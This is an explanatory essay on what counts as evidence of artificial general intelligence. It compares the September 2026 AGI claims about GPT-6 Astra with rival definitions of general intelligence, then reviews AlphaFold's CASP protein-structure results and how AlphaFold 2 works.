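# Early signs of artificial general intelligence in language models and AlphaFold: what counts as evidence

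## The question and the two kinds of system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with a broad range of abilities at about human level or above, though researchers dispute the exact criterion. People have pointed to two kinds of system as early signs of it. Language models handle a wide range of tasks unevenly, while AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. In September 2026 some went further and announced that AGI was here. On 3 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on the social network X that "AGI has arrived".

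Brockman hedged on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he told reporters he thought the company was there but left readers to decide for themselves. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said most people's threshold for AGI might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one.

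Huang attached no such conditions. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had supplied the chips for Astra's training, so he had a commercial interest in the statement, though that does not make it false. He had also declared AGI achieved once before, in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him the unusual test of whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). By August he was telling investors that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The word "general" seems to add little to a claim limited to certain tasks.

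On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs the field's own research conference and journal, published a reply, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. According to The Next Web, however, Brockman relied on a definition OpenAI has used, "systems generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans that phrase refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with the help of which tools. The society's complaint holds on either account, because no result could count against the claim until someone answers those questions.

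Critics of the claims have a similar problem, because a standard tests nothing if either side changes it after seeing the result. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". A post by the consultancy Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, quotes him and objects that he had helped to develop one definition of AGI but then argued from a different list of ten requirements, several of them closer to superintelligence.

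### What the two kinds of system do

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings. To train the model, developers split an enormous body of writing into short pieces called tokens and give the network the opening of a passage. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the settings slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can continue passages that were not in its training text by picking a token, adding it to the text and running again on the longer text.

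That first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. To change this, developers train it further on examples of instructions carried out well. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment among the model's ingredients. Alignment is the work of making a model's behavior match what people intend.

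A model can also act by writing commands instead of prose, such as a search, a line of code or a mouse click. Software around the model carries out each command and returns the result as new input, and this repeats until the task ends. People call a model used this way an agent. In a demonstration Fried describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Brockman told Stratechery that control of a screen, keyboard and mouse is almost a universal connector, because it lets an AI use programs it cannot access any other way. He was also struck by how far models get with memory by simply writing notes to themselves in a scratchpad.

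Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. For many proteins, its predictions come close to laboratory measurements. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or carry out everyday tasks, so the case for treating it as an early sign of AGI rests on the difficulty of the one problem it handles, which biologists had worked on for about half a century.

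### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than either system. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 when warning about future weapons in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper he prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant machines that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind.

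The current usage arose separately. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful and broadly capable AI. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would provoke colleagues, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, the best-known specialized system.

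People who used the term "artificial general intelligence" wanted to contrast it with work on single tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes the term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Some researchers felt that the field had settled for mastering games and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that split researchers into those with a serious aim and those supposedly wasting their time. She points out that much of the "narrow" work later helped advance machine intelligence.

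Goertzel (2007) suggested that, in practice, an AGI is a system that can reflect on itself and can creatively learn and adapt. In a later survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) wrote that human-level AGI may be fairly easy to recognize once it exists, for instance in a robot that graduates from a university, but that measures of partial progress are far more contentious. That difficulty now matters most, because early signs are by definition partial.

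### Generality and level of performance

Much of the confusion in the September claims comes from conflating generality with level of performance. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn, and level of performance is how well it does any one of them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. AlphaFold is more like the calculator. Its task is much harder than arithmetic, but greater accuracy at that task would raise its level of performance without making it more general.

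The training task alone does not show whether a system is general or specialist. A language model learns from a single task, predicting the next word, just as a chess engine learns chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that this task is special because predicting arbitrary text well requires considerable knowledge of the world. A specialist system is therefore better described as one that is built and trained for one kind of task and has abilities only within that kind. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, is not persuaded that today's models count as general. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet. His objection concerns how much data a system needs to acquire its abilities, which a list of those abilities does not show.

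Level of performance is also harder to state for a broad system than for a narrow one. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Walsh is judging Astra by its weakest abilities, while someone impressed by its best results is judging it by its strongest. They can both be right about a system that is very strong at some things and weak at others, which the literature often calls "jagged". Whether such a system counts as AGI depends on whether the definition sets a minimum for every ability or only requires a good average.

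Breadth also has to belong to one system. Within days of the claims, OpenAI released a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society noted that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and that Astra had formalized and verified it. Combining the achievements of several models shows what a company can do, but tends to overstate how general any one model is.

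### Tests, and how much a result is worth

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. A harness is the software around a model that controls the model's input, what information is kept between steps and which tools the model can use.

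Each of these can change what a score means. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, so that tier can measure little further improvement in stronger models. Its score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, left more room for improvement. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. On contamination, Mitchell objects to giving machines the bar exam or the SAT because such tests cannot distinguish an AI that regurgitates its training data from one that learns flexibly.

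Her objection has a precise form. Take two hypotheses about a system: that it is general, or that it is a specialist whose skills stop at the edge of its training. A result supports generality only if it is likelier to come from a general system than from a specialist, and the strength of the support is the ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem then gives the update, with odds meaning the probability of "general" divided by the probability of "specialist":

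odds after the result = odds before × P(result if general) ÷ P(result if specialist)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose we start out 20% confident that a system is general, which makes the odds 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The system then wins at a single demanding task. A general system might do that with probability 0.5, and a specialist trained for the task with probability 0.4. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.25, so the odds rise to about 0.31. Our confidence rises only to about 24%, because a specialist is almost as likely to win as a general system.

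Now suppose instead that the system succeeds on a range of tasks unlike anything in its training. A general system would do this with probability 0.6 and a specialist with probability 0.1. The ratio is 6, so the odds rise to 1.5 and confidence reaches 60%. Failure on these tasks, which has probability 0.4 for a general system and 0.9 for a specialist, would lower confidence to 10%, while failure at the single task would lower it only to about 17%.

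Contamination weakens the evidence by raising the second probability, the chance that a specialist passes. If copies of the supposedly unfamiliar tasks had leaked into the training data, that chance might be 0.5 instead of 0.1. Even if the general system's chance stayed at 0.6, the same success would then raise confidence that the system is general to only about 23%.

A long table of high scores can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent results. A second success with a ratio of 6 would raise confidence from 60% to 90% if its tasks were independent of the first. If the two benchmarks are so similar that any system passing one will pass the other, confidence stays at 60%.

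For AlphaFold, the calculation answers a slightly different question. The system's inputs and outputs already settle whether it is general, but its success might support the claim that similar techniques, applied more widely, could lead to general systems. With language models, the dispute is about the systems themselves, and the first probability in the ratio is also hard to estimate, because it depends on what counts as a general system. A system might be able to build a company that meets Fridman's billion-dollar standard without being able to learn unfamiliar puzzles quickly, or the reverse.

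## Theory: definitions of general intelligence and what each accepts as evidence

The definition of "general" determines which tasks count, and therefore how strongly a result supports the claim that a system is general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the rival definitions by two criteria. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is whether the tasks include everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

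Test scores are evidence of general intelligence if it is defined by what a system can do. A definition based on learning also requires a record of how the system reached those scores, including what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the difference by asking whether a young child, who learns quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately reflects experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of answers. In their view, intelligence lies in how quickly a system adapts.

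### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. Their informal definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they describe every task as an exchange of signals. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

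In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices and changes the guess, so the game also tests learning.

An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is a weighted sum of its results in all such environments:

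Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long string of coin flips almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it.

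Each environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit of complexity. One environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts as much as 1,024 environments with 20-bit descriptions. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favor agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Under this rule, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

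*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the weights largely determine the ranking. An agent could score well by mastering simple environments while failing in the complicated ones people care about. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language alters K by at most a constant, which they expect to be small. But even a constant of 20 bits could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

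Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program by working out what each one does, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. More computing time improves the estimate but never guarantees that it is final. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

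The formula can still rank some systems. Legg and Hutter apply it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which earns a very high reward in chess and very little elsewhere. Chess is a single environment with a small weight, so Deep Blue's total is very low. They rank it below a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation, because that program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AlphaFold would score no higher than Deep Blue, however accurate its predictions. A language model can take part in any environment that someone can describe in text, so its score would depend mainly on how well it learns from rewards as it goes. Exams that test stored knowledge provide little evidence of that ability.

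### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gives a definition based on learning that is closer to being testable. He argues that skill is a product of intelligence but a poor measure of it, because developers who know a task in advance can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over a stated range of tasks.

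The measurement has to account for three things: what the system knows before it starts learning (priors), the data or practice it then receives (experience), and how far the test goes beyond what the priors and experience cover (generalization difficulty).

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. A benchmark that records only the final standard would score them equally. Under Chollet's definition, the first program is far more intelligent, unless its designer built in a good strategy. If the test deals the same hands as the practice games, the result is little evidence of intelligence in either program, because both could reach that standard by memory alone.

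To compare machines fairly with people, Chollet proposes tests that assume only the knowledge humans are born with. He bases his list of that knowledge on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology with four parts: objects and how they move, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple arithmetic, and basic geometry. Such tests cannot use language, or even learned symbols such as arrows. His ARC-AGI puzzles apply this idea.

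AlphaFold gets little credit under this definition because its developers designed and trained it for the one task it does well. Language models are harder to judge. Their training text amounts to an enormous quantity of experience, so quickly learning something absent from that text would be much stronger evidence than high exam marks, which are weak evidence. But Chollet also writes that researchers should not use a test of such learning on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. A model that has read countless descriptions of puzzles arguably has such priors, so if it passes, researchers still have to work out how much of the skill it already had before the test.

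*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. The definition also has a practical limit, because an employer choosing software to do the accounts may not care how much data it took to train.

### Levels of AGI

Legg later helped write a framework that compares systems with people, although he and Hutter had wanted a measure that made no reference to humans. The framework, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), arranges systems in a grid. One column is for narrow systems, built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows are levels of performance.

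Level 0 is for systems without AI, such as a calculator. At Level 1, "Emerging", a system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human. The next three levels require a system to reach at least a given percentile of skilled adults: the 50th for Level 2 ("Competent"), the 90th for Level 3 ("Expert") and the 99th for Level 4 ("Exceptional"). At Level 5, "Superhuman", a system outperforms everyone. From Level 2 upward, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

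A general system earns a level by reaching its threshold on most cognitive tasks. This partly addresses the problem of uneven profiles. A system at the 99th percentile on four of ten equally important tasks and at the 40th on the other six would average about the 64th percentile. It would not be a Competent AGI, because it reaches the required 50th percentile on only four tasks. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on most tasks could qualify even if it is very weak on the others.

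Morris and colleagues placed AlphaFold at the top of the narrow column, as superhuman narrow AI. They put the chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, at the bottom of the general column, as "Emerging AGI". Those chatbots were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks, such as mathematics and questions that required factual accuracy. At the time, no public system had reached Competent AGI, the level Morris and colleagues thought best matched many earlier ideas of AGI.

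The authors describe these placements as approximate and say that clear ratings will require a standard set of tasks. Without one, two evaluators could choose different tasks and give the same model different levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. It also finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks, and both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. In a follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge that existing benchmarks do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They propose a framework of cognitive abilities to address these problems.

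### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The natural evidence is a comparison between paid workers and AI systems doing real jobs with little supervision. Morris and colleagues credit the definition with focusing on what systems can do and with offering economic value as a possible measure. They match it to Level 4 of their own scale, well above the level they consider typical of earlier definitions.

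Morris and colleagues also find gaps in the definition. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. A system might also be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing, and so create no economic value. It is also unclear whether the definition covers physical work. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, but OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that OpenAI did not mean to include robots.

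OpenAI has reportedly used a quite different standard in private. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports of an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system that only designed drugs would qualify if it earned enough, while a far broader system that lost money might not. In September 2026, Brockman relied on a third standard, "systems generally smarter than humans", and a product could meet one of the three without meeting the others.

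### Generality in degrees

Levels of AGI has several rows for performance but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but argue that generality also comes in degrees. They propose five grades of generality, plus a zero grade for systems that can do nothing in any domain, and rate four systems as examples.

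| Grade | What the system can do | Systems they rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | Master a closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work across several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Work across most domains of human cognitive tasks | None |
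| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task in every domain | None |

The scale gives a driving system and a Go program different grades, whereas a single "narrow" column groups them together. It is still coarse, since ChatGPT-3.5 and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a grade. It also does not specify how well a system must perform in a domain for that domain to count. Many chatbots might reach G.4 if the bar were low, but few people would if it were set at expert level. A grade therefore needs to be paired with a level of performance, as in the grid of Morris and colleagues.

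### Whether humans are general

Most of these definitions use humans as the model of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that humans are general in any meaningful way. They argue that evolution specialized humans for survival in the physical world, and that humans seem general to themselves because they cannot see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Because computers play far better, Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

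Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected LeCun's position in a December 2025 post on X, accusing him of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". As Goldfeder and colleagues report his argument, Hassabis considers the brain general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation. Given enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that humans have neither general nor universal intelligence, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

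The chess example is weak because it concerns level of performance rather than range. Carlsen learned to play chess very well, so the game is within his range even though machines play better. Chollet offers better evidence. People quickly find a nearly optimal shortest route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They solve two-dimensional puzzles well and three-dimensional ones less well, and they are effectively unable to solve four-dimensional ones. These are gaps in range, and they are surprisingly close to tasks people do easily.

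Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that any two methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. This average gives every problem equal weight. Chollet agrees that human generality is limited, but points out that the problems relevant to our universe are not uniformly distributed. Goldfeder and colleagues also call universal intelligence infeasible because a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This argument makes the same mistake of treating every task as equally important. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the weights add up to a finite total, so a finite number of environments carries nearly all the weight, and a system could concentrate on those.

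Hassabis's argument doesn't establish general intelligence, because a laptop with unlimited memory could also carry out any computation, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Discovering the right program from data is also much harder than following one, and it requires assumptions that suit some problems better than others. The phrase "given enough time" leaves out efficiency, which Chollet's definition measures.

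Much of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies its tasks. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that generality is meaningless without a stated set of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. Humans perform well on a broad range of the tasks that matter to them, but only on a narrow range of all computable tasks. Majumdar similarly objects to "human-level" as a definition because people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools.

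The remaining factual question is how far a learner can go beyond what shaped it. Chollet notes that humans have gone a long way, since they play the piano and do linear algebra, which evolution did not prepare them for. For a language model, the question is how far it can go beyond its training data.

### Proposals to replace the term

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to pursue "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They fault OpenAI's definition because evaluators would face an ever-growing list of tasks, but their own proposal has the same problem. They don't define "useful", and evaluators would have to choose which tasks the systems should learn before comparing their learning speeds.

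Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the field should drop AGI as its guiding goal. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people share a word and assume they share an aim. Another is "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a system's supposed flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, its capacity to be trained for any task, and its success on data it has not seen. They recommend replacing the single goal with many specific ones, chosen with the help of more disciplines and communities.

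They consider the reply that better definitions would solve the problem, and credit Levels of AGI with separating some of the disagreements. But they think that a single unifying goal conflicts with the variety they want, and that the words "intelligence" and "general" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. Their argument is about what the field should aim for. Someone could accept all of it and still want to know how broad a particular system is, and their demand for specific claims would make that easier to determine.

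Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, keep generality and discard intelligence. They define a model's generality as its average performance over tasks drawn from a distribution Q, with performance on each task scaled from 0 to 1:

generality of M = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

The structure resembles that of Legg and Hutter's formula, with Q in place of the complexity weights. Dhar and colleagues reject two more assumptions that they find in much testing, which they call "stability" and "realism". Stability is the idea that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability. Realism is the idea that a hidden property called intelligence produces the scores.

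They illustrate the difference with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who optimizes for all three sports succeeds. The one who assumes that only handball and badminton matter builds a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds none that fits every sport. The example assumes that last result, and only data can show whether real scores have a common source.

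Their empirical evidence is that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI do not always rank higher on LMArena, which compares models by human preference. This shows that the two measure different things, but it does not show which is the better guide to ability.

Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average can also hide an uneven profile, so they add a curve that shows how a model's success changes with task difficulty. They propose the reciprocal of that curve's spread as a second measure of generality. This measure can fall as a model improves. If a model solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, then improves to solve every task up to twice that difficulty, its generality under their formula falls by a factor of about 2.8. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of the model's capability.

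### AlphaFold and a language model under each definition

The table below applies the definitions to AlphaFold and GPT-6 Astra. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold themselves, and the other entries are inferences from the wording of each definition. AlphaFold fails every definition that requires breadth and could pass only the reported profit test. Whether Astra qualifies depends much more on the definition, because its breadth is clear but its speed of learning and its weakest abilities are disputed.

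| Definition | Evidence required | AlphaFold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Reward collected across all computable environments, with simple ones weighted most | Very low, like Deep Blue | Probably much higher than AlphaFold, but nobody can calculate an exact score |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Speed of learning new tasks, with priors and experience on record | Low, because its skill comes from design and training for one task | Open; success on unfamiliar tasks counts, after an allowance for its vast training |
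| Levels of AGI | Comparison with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and an ability to learn new skills | Superhuman, but narrow | General; the level depends on an agreed set of tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Better results than humans in most paid work, with high autonomy | Fails | Open; needs results from many occupations and a decision on physical work |
| Reported profit test | Capacity to generate $100 billion in profits | Could pass without becoming any broader | Depends on earnings, whatever its breadth |
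| Degrees of generality | Success across different domains | G.1, like AlphaGo | At least G.3; G.4 requires most human cognitive domains |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Speed of learning useful tasks, to a standard above human level | Fails, because it cannot take up other tasks | Open; high scores on familiar tasks do not settle it |
| Average performance over tasks | Scores on a representative sample of tasks | Near zero, unless the sample consists mostly of protein problems | Depends on the sample, and an average may hide weak spots |

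## A blind contest: AlphaFold's results and what they were taken to show

The evidence of how well AlphaFold does its one task is unusually good. It comes from CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that nobody has published yet.

### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Reading a protein's sequence costs little, but working out its shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reported about 180 million known sequences and about 170,000 known structures.

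In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed experimentally that a protein's sequence determines its shape, so in principle a computer should be able to predict the shape from the sequence. Trying every possible shape would take far too long. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) cites an estimate that a chain of 100 residues would need about 10^52 years to find its shape by random search, although most small proteins fold within seconds. Simulating the forces between atoms has worked only for proteins of up to about 80 residues.

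In the early 1990s researchers reported rapid progress, but their methods did poorly in practice. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) says some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning the researchers already knew the structures they were predicting. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP in 1994 to prevent this.

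The organizers collect the sequences of about 100 proteins whose structures laboratories have only just solved or are still working on, so the teams can't look up the answers. Teams typically have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. They know the teams only by number, so they can't favor anyone.

Teams may still use the known structures of similar proteins, which helps a great deal. CASP's hardest category, free modeling, is for targets with no detectable relative of known structure. In the first contest, predictions for such targets were essentially random.

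The 2020 contest included an extra check against cheating. AlphaFold 2's predictions looked so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the team was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas and his colleagues, who were also assessors, had X-ray data on a microbe's protein but had failed for almost ten years to work out its structure. They entered it as a target, and the team can't have copied the answer because nobody had it. The assessors' method of interpreting the data needed a starting guess that was close to correct, and AlphaFold 2's prediction was close enough to give them the structure.

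### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP's main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the laboratory structure as closely as possible and measures how far each residue's central carbon atom is from its correct position. The unit is the angstrom (Å), a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score is the average of four percentages:

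GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their correct positions. Suppose a protein has 100 residues, with 60 within 1 Å, 80 within 2 Å, 95 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å. The score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) ÷ 4, or about 84. A prediction that gets half the chain right and badly misplaces the other half still scores about 50. An average of the errors could make that prediction look as bad as one that is wrong everywhere.

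Lupas and colleagues describe scores around 20 as largely random, around 50 as correct in overall shape, and around 70 as accurate in overall shape and local detail. Moult informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory results, while Lupas and colleagues set that threshold at 95. AlphaFold 2's median falls between these two thresholds, which is one reason people disagreed about whether it had "solved" the problem.

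### The results of 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered in 2018 and won. AlphaFold's median score on free-modeling targets was 58.9, compared with about 40 for the best team in 2016. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, estimated that this gain was about 1.8 times the recent rate of progress between contests. AlphaFold beat the runner-up, the Zhang group, by a wider margin than usual, but it produced the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

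In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a completely redesigned system, had a median score of 92.4. On many of the hardest targets it scored above 80, while the next-best prediction scored below 60. David Baker's group had adopted some of DeepMind's 2018 ideas but still came a "very distant second", according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020).

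| Measure | AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Median GDT_TS, all targets | 68.5 | 92.4 |
| Median GDT_TS, free modeling | 58.9 | 87.0 |
| Targets on which it was best | About a third | 88 of 97 |
| Comparison with the next-best team | 68.3 to 48.2 in the assessors' ranking for harder targets (higher is better) | Median backbone error of 0.96 Å to 2.8 Å (lower is better) |

DeepMind reported the 2018 ranking in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*. The ranking adds up how many standard deviations each team scored above the average entry on each target. The 2020 error figures come from *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) and leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each protein. With those residues included, AlphaFold 2's typical error was about 1.6 Å.

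AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five targets. Three were parts of larger complexes, so their shapes depended on neighboring proteins that the system did not model. Laboratories had determined the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance, which can be less accurate than X-ray crystallography, so errors in the experimental structures might have contributed to the low scores. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) reported scores above 90 for about two-thirds of the targets and claimed a solution only for single proteins.

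### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases containing billions of sequences for relatives of the target protein, often the same protein in other species. It lines up their sequences so that matching residues share a column, in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. This table contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose residues 12 and 80 are far apart along the chain, but species with a larger residue at position 12 tend to have a smaller one at position 80. The two residues probably touch in the folded protein, and evolution has preserved the fit between them. AlphaFold 2 can also use any known structures of similar proteins.

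The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works with two tables. One contains the related sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues in the target, which comes to represent their relative position. Both tables pass through 48 blocks of calculations. In each block, patterns in the sequences update the pair table, and the pair table influences which residues the network compares in the sequences.

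The comparisons use attention, a technique researchers first developed for machine translation and also used in language models. As Bouatta and colleagues explain, each item, such as a word or a residue, gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares one item's query with every other item's key, and the better the match, the more of the other item's value it passes to the first. Training determines what the lists contain, so nobody has to specify in advance which residues matter to each other.

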